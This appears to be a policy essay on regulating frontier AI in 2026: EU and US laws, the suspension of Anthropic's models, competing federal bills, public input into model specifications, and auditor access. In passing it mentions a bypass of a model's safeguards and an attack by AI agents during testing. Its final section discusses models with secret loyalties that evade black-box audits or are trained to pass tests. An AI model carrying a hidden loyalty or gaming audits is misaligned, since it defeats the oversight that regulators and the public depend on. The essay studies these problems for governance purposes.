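The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. All these developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category.

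The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model that an American developer uses only internally.

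California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and generally gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

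California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with annual sales of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion.

### The summer of 2026

Congress had passed no comparable law, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a frontier model. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security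 Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that part of it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, largely accepted this and concluded that the administration still had little appetite for regulating the industry. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, was more cautious, warning that developers could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and the list of trusted partners. Kristian Stout, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), approved of keeping the review voluntary but worried that it might favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

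Ten days after the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Fable to the public three days before the ban. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the ban as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

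Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that the US government had helped to test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the problem, since its main product had just gone offline, but if its account is roughly right, the government recalled a model over a weakness that competing models shared.

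The government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and on 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

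Ball had argued on 26 June, in *What Should Be Done* on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the voluntary scheme had in practice become a licensing system, and that nobody, not even the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. Ball had a stake in the matter. Eight days earlier he had announced that he was joining OpenAI, whose new model was one of those affected, and he started there on 6 July as head of strategic futures, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). His post carries a note that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

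Ball wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. Fable was back within a week, and GPT-5.6 followed soon afterwards. His complaint about the missing criteria has held up better. The administration reportedly finished its framework for covered models in early August and declined to publish it, so the public could not tell what had changed between the refusal and the approval. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank with very different politics from Ball's, also concluded that the government had in effect created a licensing system.

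Ball agrees that the risks are serious and that the government must act on them. He objects partly because each week of delay is expensive for developers, who recover a significant share of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. He also thinks companies can only learn which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use a model. This is a fair argument against long reviews, but it is less persuasive against releasing a model in stages, which gives a developer some experience of real use before everyone has access.

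The events of that summer support the strongest claim for state supervision, because officials made a company withdraw a model in one evening, which no auditor could have done. But the events also suggest that officials were focused on the wrong stage of development. The order mainly covered the period shortly before a release. The Hugging Face attack came eleven days after Fable returned, from agents in OpenAI's own testing, and the government had no system that required the company to report what those agents were doing.

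### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic later shared its own draft bill privately with members of Congress, and Politico obtained a copy. Both bills would replace improvised restrictions with a statute that combines disclosure duties, outside evaluators and an emergency power to stop a model. The table uses the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act as introduced. It uses Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* for Anthropic's draft.

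| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger spenders | Makers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| Outside evaluators | Annual audits for large developers; continuing assessment for the very largest | Regular reviews of every covered developer |
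| Evaluator's deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Harm that justifies a stop | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who can order a stop | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws on the same subjects | Overridden | Overridden |

The plans differ most on how officials could halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary finding, and the developer could challenge the order afterwards. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would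 have to persuade a judge first, and no other federal agency could halt a model.

Anthropic's version gives a developer better protection against a mistaken or malicious order. If it had been law in June, the department could not have switched off Fable by letter. But a judge would have to decide quickly on technical evidence that few judges could assess. The FRONTIER Act's approach is probably better for a real emergency if the hearing afterwards is quick and the secretary has to prove the case, as the bill requires.

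The 72-hour deadline seems too long for some emergencies. The attack on Hugging Face took place over three days, so an evaluator who noticed it at the start and used the full 72 hours might have reported it after it was over. The deadline could still work for a danger that builds slowly, but the developer would need a duty to stop an attack in progress and report it at once.

It is unclear whether either emergency power would have applied to that attack. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. To use either power, officials would have had to show that the same agents were likely to cause harm on that scale soon. A high threshold protects developers from officials who overreact, but it means officials would have to handle most warnings through ordinary inspections and fines.

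The FRONTIER Act has a looser standard for the ongoing assessments. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model was expected to produce $5 trillion of benefits and had a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm would be $2 trillion, so the model would pass. A developer can easily forecast enormous benefits, and the people who would bear the harm might see little of the benefit. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, whatever the benefits, would be harder for a developer to argue its way past.

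Both plans also do little to address the deliberate misuse of a developer's discretion. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts an unauthorised change to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. If an employee secretly trained a model to favour somebody, the company would therefore have to report it once it noticed. If the chief executive ordered the same change, the company might not have to report it, because the change would be authorised. Edits to a system prompt, like those at xAI, would not have to be reported either, because they leave the weights unchanged. Legislators may have good reasons to keep regulators out of ordinary disputes about what a chatbot says, but they could require developers to report any hidden loyalty, whoever approved it.

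### What the new Congress may change

The next Congress meets in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Trahan was already reworking it in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require developers to report more kinds of incident, and to disclose any recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and submit to audits of it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

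Developers complain that differing state rules are expensive to follow, which is a reasonable objection from companies that release the same model everywhere. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act already exist, while the federal replacement would need new officials and several sets of regulations before it could work properly. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid a gap in supervision in the meantime.

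Other members of Congress want to go much further. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, which some existing models may already have to some degree, so the bill could affect far more than its title suggests. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for individual employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

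Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote for them. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, and that lawmakers still disagree about the core of any law.

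The change of majority will have a more immediate effect on investigations, because committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's signature. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the dismissed researchers could only ask for an answer, but from January their party's committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Although hearings are often theatrical and seldom technical, they can put internal emails and sworn testimony on the public record.

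### Whether officials know enough

The US government's main team of AI testers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so its role depends heavily on whoever runs the department.

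According to Ball, senior officials dismissed a new director of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within a few days of his appointment. Other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and could not talk to other agencies. Ball adds that nobody he knows in the administration has experience of frontier AI. He is only one source, and his new employer negotiates with these officials, but he has inside knowledge from working in this administration's White House.

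If he is right, the government took its most forceful action against an AI model while many of its specialists were idle. That is a serious criticism of this administration, but a much weaker argument that governments cannot acquire the expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired more than a hundred technical staff, including people from leading developers, and it helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Unlike a regulator, it cannot compel a developer to cooperate.

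More money would help, and a draft bill from Trahan and Obernolte in June would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years. That is a large sum for a small agency, but only half of what Anthropic expects to spend each year on its partnership with Accenture. The FRONTIER Act would license verification organizations to do much of the testing, which would save officials some work. Officials would still need enough specialists of their own to recognise a bad assessment. The FAA did not have enough when it relied on Boeing.

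### Whether the industry would control its supervisor

CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. Hatheway doubts that an agency with this role can be an independent evaluator, however rigorous its tests. CAISI, like METR, depends on developers for access, and officials who want the next voluntary agreement have a reason to avoid disputes over the last one. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence.

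The job market creates another risk, because an official who hopes to work for a developer may not want to offend one. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, where companies offer pay that universities cannot match. Governments struggle to match it too. Ball moved from the White House to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and then to OpenAI. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he said that he would help to shape the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. He has often criticised both the government and the industry, so he is not a good example of a captured official. Still, a ban on working for a supervised company for a year or two after leaving a regulator would be sensible, even if it made recruitment harder.

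Developers can also influence the rules before a regulator exists. Anthropic's draft bill would allow companies to pay their evaluators directly if the pay did not depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act, which no developer wrote, would also let large developers pay their own auditors. Company money or drafting does not prove that a rule is bad, but both bills would give auditors a reason to please their clients.

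An industry has a harder time winning over several supervisors than one. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack while the White House was praising self-policing. The FRONTIER Act would keep some of this variety by letting state attorneys general receive reports and seek fines of up to $1 million a day, but it would bar states from adding their own safety duties. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would also report each year on whether verification organizations were still independent of the industry.

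### When the government is the danger

Officials who can block a model can also demand changes to it. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly require a developer, as a condition of release, to make its model treat political subjects in a certain way. Officials who did this would join the small group of people who program the models. The administration could also name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, so that only that party had the best models. These cases are hypothetical, but they would be hard to detect if the criteria were unpublished and the decisions secret.

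The clearest warning about state supervision is a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. Anthropic wanted to keep barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work around the same time.

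The department had a reasonable argument that the government should decide, because an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights and whom it watches, and a company's executives do not. The argument deserves serious consideration from people who think AI developers have too much unchecked power. But the department could have ended the contract and bought a model from another company. The label went further by putting pressure on other military contractors to stop using Claude and showing every developer what might happen if it refused a government request.

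The courts only partly protected Anthropic. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while the case continued. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration was still fighting for the label in court after the Fable restrictions.

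There is little evidence that those restrictions were more retaliation. The Center for American Progress, which is very critical of Trump, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI was on better terms with the government and still had to limit GPT-5.6. But outsiders could not tell a security decision from a political one, and developers had to guess. In July a senior Pentagon official publicly attacked Ball's views on regulation, and Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested that this might complicate OpenAI's relations with the administration. If a company needs officials' goodwill to release a model, its staff may hesitate to criticise those officials.

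Judicial review is the most familiar safeguard, but it often comes late. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and Anthropic obeyed them while it negotiated. An 18-day order could begin and end within the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for a provisional order, so the act's hearing would have to take place within days to be of much use. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, especially when the evidence is classified.

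Published standards would make a court's job easier. Some test questions have to stay secret so that developers can't train their models to pass and criminals can't learn from them. The government could still publish which dangers it tests for, what result leads to a restriction, how a developer can appeal and how long a decision may take. Anthropic asked for something like this on the day it lost Fable, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

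Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a twice-yearly report on their use. The Center for American Progress would also consider letting Congress overturn a restriction. This oversight works best when the president's opponents control at least one chamber, as they will from January, and is much less reliable when members of Congress fear offending a president from their own party.

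Legislators could also give the power to someone less dependent on the president. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at any time, and on an under secretary whom the secretary appoints. A bipartisan commission whose members served long terms would be harder for a president to pressure, although Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. Whoever has the power, the law should limit it to specified dangers, forbid demands about a model's political views, and require a record of every official request to change how a model behaves.

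All these safeguards deal with the government as a regulator of AI. They would do less about the government as a user of it, because the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. Military secrecy explains part of this exemption. But a model with a singular or secret loyalty could do the most harm in armies and security services, so models built for them also need inspectors, who should have security clearance and a duty to report to Congress as well as to the president.

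## A public say in what is programmed

Even if a regulator could block every dangerous model, someone would still have to decide what the safe ones say about abortion and whether they help a campaign write an attack advert. Safety tests can't settle these questions, because well-informed people with good intentions answer them differently. At present, a developer's staff answer them for everyone who uses the product, through the model specification and training.

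Some critics object to this even if the staff choose well. People governed well by a ruler nobody chose may still have a reasonable complaint.

### Legitimacy and safety

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) treats legitimacy as a goal separate from safety. Alignment is about whether an AI system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, while legitimacy, as he uses the word, is about what gives anyone the right to set those objectives and whether the people who live with the system accept that right. His main evidence is social media, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet left many of them asking why a handful of companies should decide who gets heard.

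Abiri uses the sociological definition of legitimacy, in which a power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that it is rightful. But by this definition, a developer with excellent public relations could become legitimate without giving anybody a say. The claim that people deserve a say therefore also needs a moral basis, such as the idea that adults should help make the rules they live under. Yudkowsky relied on a similar idea when he denied programmers a larger vote than anyone else.

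A developer could reply that nobody votes on a newspaper's editorial line, and readers who dislike it can buy a different paper. This is a good reply where people choose their own chatbot from many, but it is less persuasive when there are only a few developers, and when employers, schools and government offices choose the model other people have to deal with.

### What a published specification allows

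The simplest way to involve the public is to publish the rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a public reference that people can use to understand, criticise and help improve the company's approach. If a model gives a slanted answer, readers can check whether the developer had promised something else, and they can also object to the promise itself.

Developers can't explain every answer a model gives, so Abiri suggests that they instead publish stable principles for the whole system, give short reasons in plain language for decisions with serious consequences, and let people ask for a review. Someone whose benefits claim was rejected with a model's help needs written reasons, though few chatbot users do.

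The rules are informative only if the model follows them. In February 2025, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it. That month, OpenAI reported progress on its own test prompts but acknowledged "significant room for growth". Readers who object to a rule can complain, but they have no power to change it.

### Anthropic's experiment of 2023

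In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public write the rules for an experimental model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match the sample by race, and they left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

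The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes, participants could add their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes in all, or about 38 each, though the researchers give an average of 34.

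A simple majority was not enough for a statement to get into the constitution. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

If 90 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B liked a statement, its score would be only 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3), even though about 69 per cent of all participants liked it, because group A was nearly twice as large. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.72, which gave the public's constitution as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own. A statement equally popular in both groups therefore needed the support of about 85 per cent of each.

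The researchers reworded the winning statements as instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. It reflected the opinions of each American political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

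These results suggest that a developer can consult the public without making its model worse. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether it followed its principles. The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The much longer constitution it published later came from its own staff and models.

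### OpenAI's consultation of 2025

OpenAI consulted a more international group about its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them from the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without having to read the specification.

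OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI was probably counting pairs of answers, in which case a random ranking would have matched half the time. OpenAI also admits that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

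The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The changes included revisions to the guidelines on political content, according to the AI news site LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

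The reviewers also considered dangers that the participants had no reason to think about. Someone who ranks a single political message won't usually ask what a million tailored copies of it could do to an election. That is a good reason for a review, but the review left OpenAI to decide which of the public's wishes to follow, and the company did not take the final proposals back to the participants. OpenAI acknowledged this and said that such an automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's order of priority, so the public had least influence over the rules that override all the others.

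### A constitution written by the public

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) would take the final decision away from the company. Each country would write its own AI constitution, and developers would have to use it in training every frontier model that operates there. He calls this a thought experiment and assumes that training a model on a constitution works as well as developers claim.

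The drafting would begin with a campaign to teach people about AI, followed by public hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, officials and representatives would then write the text in private, to make compromise easier. Finally, voters or an elected body would approve or reject it. Ireland did something similar with its abortion law. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens debated the subject and made recommendations in 2017, and voters decided in a referendum the following year.

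Abiri also proposes an AI court, where people could complain that a model had broken the constitution. In one of his examples, an AI lending system rejects qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. The court would publish its decisions, and developers would use them to train later models. Constantly retraining models already in use would be too expensive, so an applicant who won might see no change in the system's behaviour until the next model. Independent auditors would test whether developers complied, and the government could fine those that didn't or protect those that did from some lawsuits.

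This plan would give supervisors an agreed standard, which they currently lack, for how a model should treat a contested subject. But it would also make abuse easier. A ruling party that controlled the national AI constitution could bias every model in the country, whereas one developer's biased specification affects only the people who use or encounter that developer's models. A short constitution would be safer. It could, for instance, ban hidden loyalties and require honesty about political facts, and leave most other choices to developers and users.

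American courts might not allow even that. Abiri points out that forcing a company to train its models on official principles could count as compelled speech, like the mandatory school flag salute that the Supreme Court struck down in 1943. A federal court has also protected a search engine's choice of results as a kind of editorial judgment. But the Supreme Court once upheld a rule requiring broadcasters to cover public issues fairly, because the public had a right to hear a range of ideas. Abiri does not predict which argument would win.

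### A standing body like Meta's Oversight Board

A developer may revise its specification several times a year and can't hold a referendum each time. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend a permanent body instead. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Yoshino and Lemos want an AI company to obey an oversight body's binding decisions and reply publicly to its advice. The company should not be able to withdraw the body's funding or dismiss members whose decisions it dislikes. Members should come from many parts of the world, publish the reasons for their decisions, and judge the company by standards it can't change for convenience, such as international human rights law. Yoshino and Lemos praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now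 hold most of the company's board seats, but object that its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve only one-year terms.

By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta had to follow its orders to remove or restore posts. It had also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had adopted about 75 per cent of them, wholly or in part. There appears to be no independent count, and the percentage could mislead because a company can accept many small suggestions and reject the few it would find burdensome.

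Other evidence suggests that the Board has much less control over Meta's rules than over individual posts. In January 2025 Meta loosened its policy on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure. The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it said that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment.

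Abiri accepts that the Board's procedures can make Meta's decisions less arbitrary. But he argues that they can justify only the way Meta moderates posts, not the fact that Meta or its chief executive has so much power over public debate. This is right but incomplete, because a company that has to obey an outside body has given up some of that power.

An AI company would also find some orders harder to carry out than Meta does. Meta can restore a deleted post in minutes, but a model may answer the same question differently each time, and retraining it takes much longer. A board for AI would probably do better to review rules than individual answers. In July 2025, for example, the board could have asked xAI why it had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and ordered the company to delete the instruction from the system prompt.

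### What the polls show

Americans want more control over AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from September 2026 in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can easily support human control when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks, and a person who wants AI to slow down may have no opinion about who should write a model specification.

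The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), which polled 1,601 Californians in the summer of 2025, found that 53 per cent strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and that 79 per cent wanted the state to protect whistleblowers who report illegal uses of AI. Respondents also wanted government, industry, universities and civil society to develop safety rules together. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in a Carnegie survey from spring 2026, roughly three in four said the government should require tests of advanced models.

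Poll answers about who should be in charge depend heavily on the options offered. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 poll of registered voters, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The industry came first, but 61 per cent chose some part of government. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, included scientific organisations among the options in its survey. Two kinds of scientific organisation and national regulators took the first three places, and AI companies came fourth.

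The public doesn't fully trust any of the possible supervisors. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Americans tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves and wanted companies and government to share the job. But in another poll, from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. The polls are therefore much better evidence of support for outside supervision in general than for any particular supervisor. They provide very little evidence about whether people want to help write a model's values themselves.

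### Who asks the questions, and which public answers

A random sample of a thousand people is enough to estimate a country's overall opinion to within about three percentage points, although critics often say that so few can't speak for millions. A thousand is far too few for an international consultation. OpenAI's participants outside the United States averaged only about 37 per country, and all of them could read English. The participants also had little time to think. Voting on a few dozen one-line statements shows people's first reactions, while members of an assembly that meets for several weekends can hear experts and change their minds.

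Majorities can also be unfair. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that Anthropic's experiment involved a kind of majority rule. The scoring method reduced this problem, because strong opposition from either group could keep a statement out. But it protected only groups large and distinctive enough for the software to find, so a small religious minority spread across both groups had no such protection. The method also tended to discard the most divisive statements, which are often about the subjects on which a developer most needs guidance. Basic rights that no vote can remove would protect small minorities better. Some questions, such as whether a safeguard against bioweapons works, are not suited to a vote.

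The companies' control over the questions is a more serious problem. OpenAI chose the prompts, and Anthropic's researchers decided which statements were relevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model could not report anything. Many AI agents can now send emails, so it would now raise a difficult question about when a model should report its user. Neither consultation appears to have asked whether the company should sell its models to armed forces or use new ones internally before release. An independent organisation could choose the questions and the participants, and the developer could be required to answer each recommendation publicly by a deadline.

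Deciding which public to consult is harder, because people all over the world use the same few models. Abiri would let each country write its own constitution for the models, but he concedes that big developers may not want to adapt their models and that small countries may be unable to force them to. Some governments would also use this power to hide facts or to turn models against minorities.

Public confidence does not guarantee that a government would use this power well. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study of 17 countries in which confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86 per cent in China and 49 per cent in the United States. If we judged legitimacy only by public confidence, a Chinese AI constitution might look more legitimate than an American one. But people who can't safely criticise their government may not give a pollster an honest answer, and even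 sincere approval from a majority would not make it right to censor everyone else.

OpenAI has suggested that it could eventually offer several sets of defaults reflecting different values. This would work well for matters of taste, such as how blunt a model should be or whether it swears. It would not protect people affected by a model someone else chose, so they would still need rules that no user, company or national majority could switch off.

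## Whether a supervisor can find out what was built in

A rule against hidden loyalties is of little use unless someone can tell when a developer has broken it. Whether an outside supervisor is an auditor, a regulator or a board that represents the public, what it can find out depends mostly on what the developer lets it see, and partly on how well the available methods work.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a supervisor can only put inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the supervisor can also examine and alter the weights. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and documents about how staff made their decisions. A supervisor may have one kind without the others, and each supports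 different conclusions.

### Querying the model

Anyone with an account can query a released model, so a supervisor needs little help from the developer to test one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers are direct evidence of how the system behaves in use. Querying also works with any internal design and carries less risk of leaking secrets than closer inspection. A bad answer proves that a problem exists. The public learned about Grok's posts on South Africa this way, without xAI's help.

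A good answer in a test proves much less than a bad one. A tester who reads 30,000 typical conversations has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs at random in one conversation in 10,000. But a model with a secret loyalty may show it only in circumstances the tester never thinks of, and then even reading 30 million conversations may not reveal it.

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. They also object that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault, and that a model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match the process that produced it. They add that a public chatbot may combine a model with filters that screen questions and answers, so a tester can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter. That matters if the company's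 staff use the same model without the filters.

When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had an interest in keeping its code private, but it was partly right. A supervisor who wants to know whether a chatbot slants its everyday answers about an election should test those answers. But this kind of testing is much less likely to reveal something that a person has deliberately hidden.

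### Examining the weights

A supervisor who has the model's weights can watch the activity inside the network while it produces an answer. She can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards bad behaviour, whereas a tester who can only query it mostly has to guess. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it quickly recovers a dangerous ability that the developer had suppressed but not removed.

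Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter people by agreeing with their politics. A supervisor who can only query the model has to judge it by comparing its answers to conservative and liberal users. If she also has the weights, she can check whether the network's internal activity differs at all between the two groups. Finding no difference would be better evidence that the model is even-handed than a long list of balanced answers.

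Evidence from interpreting a network is valuable because it can suggest that a fault is absent. But the tools for interpreting networks are still imperfect, and researchers have fully explained how networks perform only some simple tasks. The weights also contain no record of who changed them or why.

Developers worry that an auditor with access to the weights might leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do, or run their tests remotely through a system that never releases the weights. They add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

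### Reading the training data and code

A model acquires a secret loyalty through training, so the training data is a natural place to look. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that only querying the model detected little, while inspecting the training data worked better. Inspectors can also find content that nobody meant to include. According to Casper and colleagues, outside researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked.

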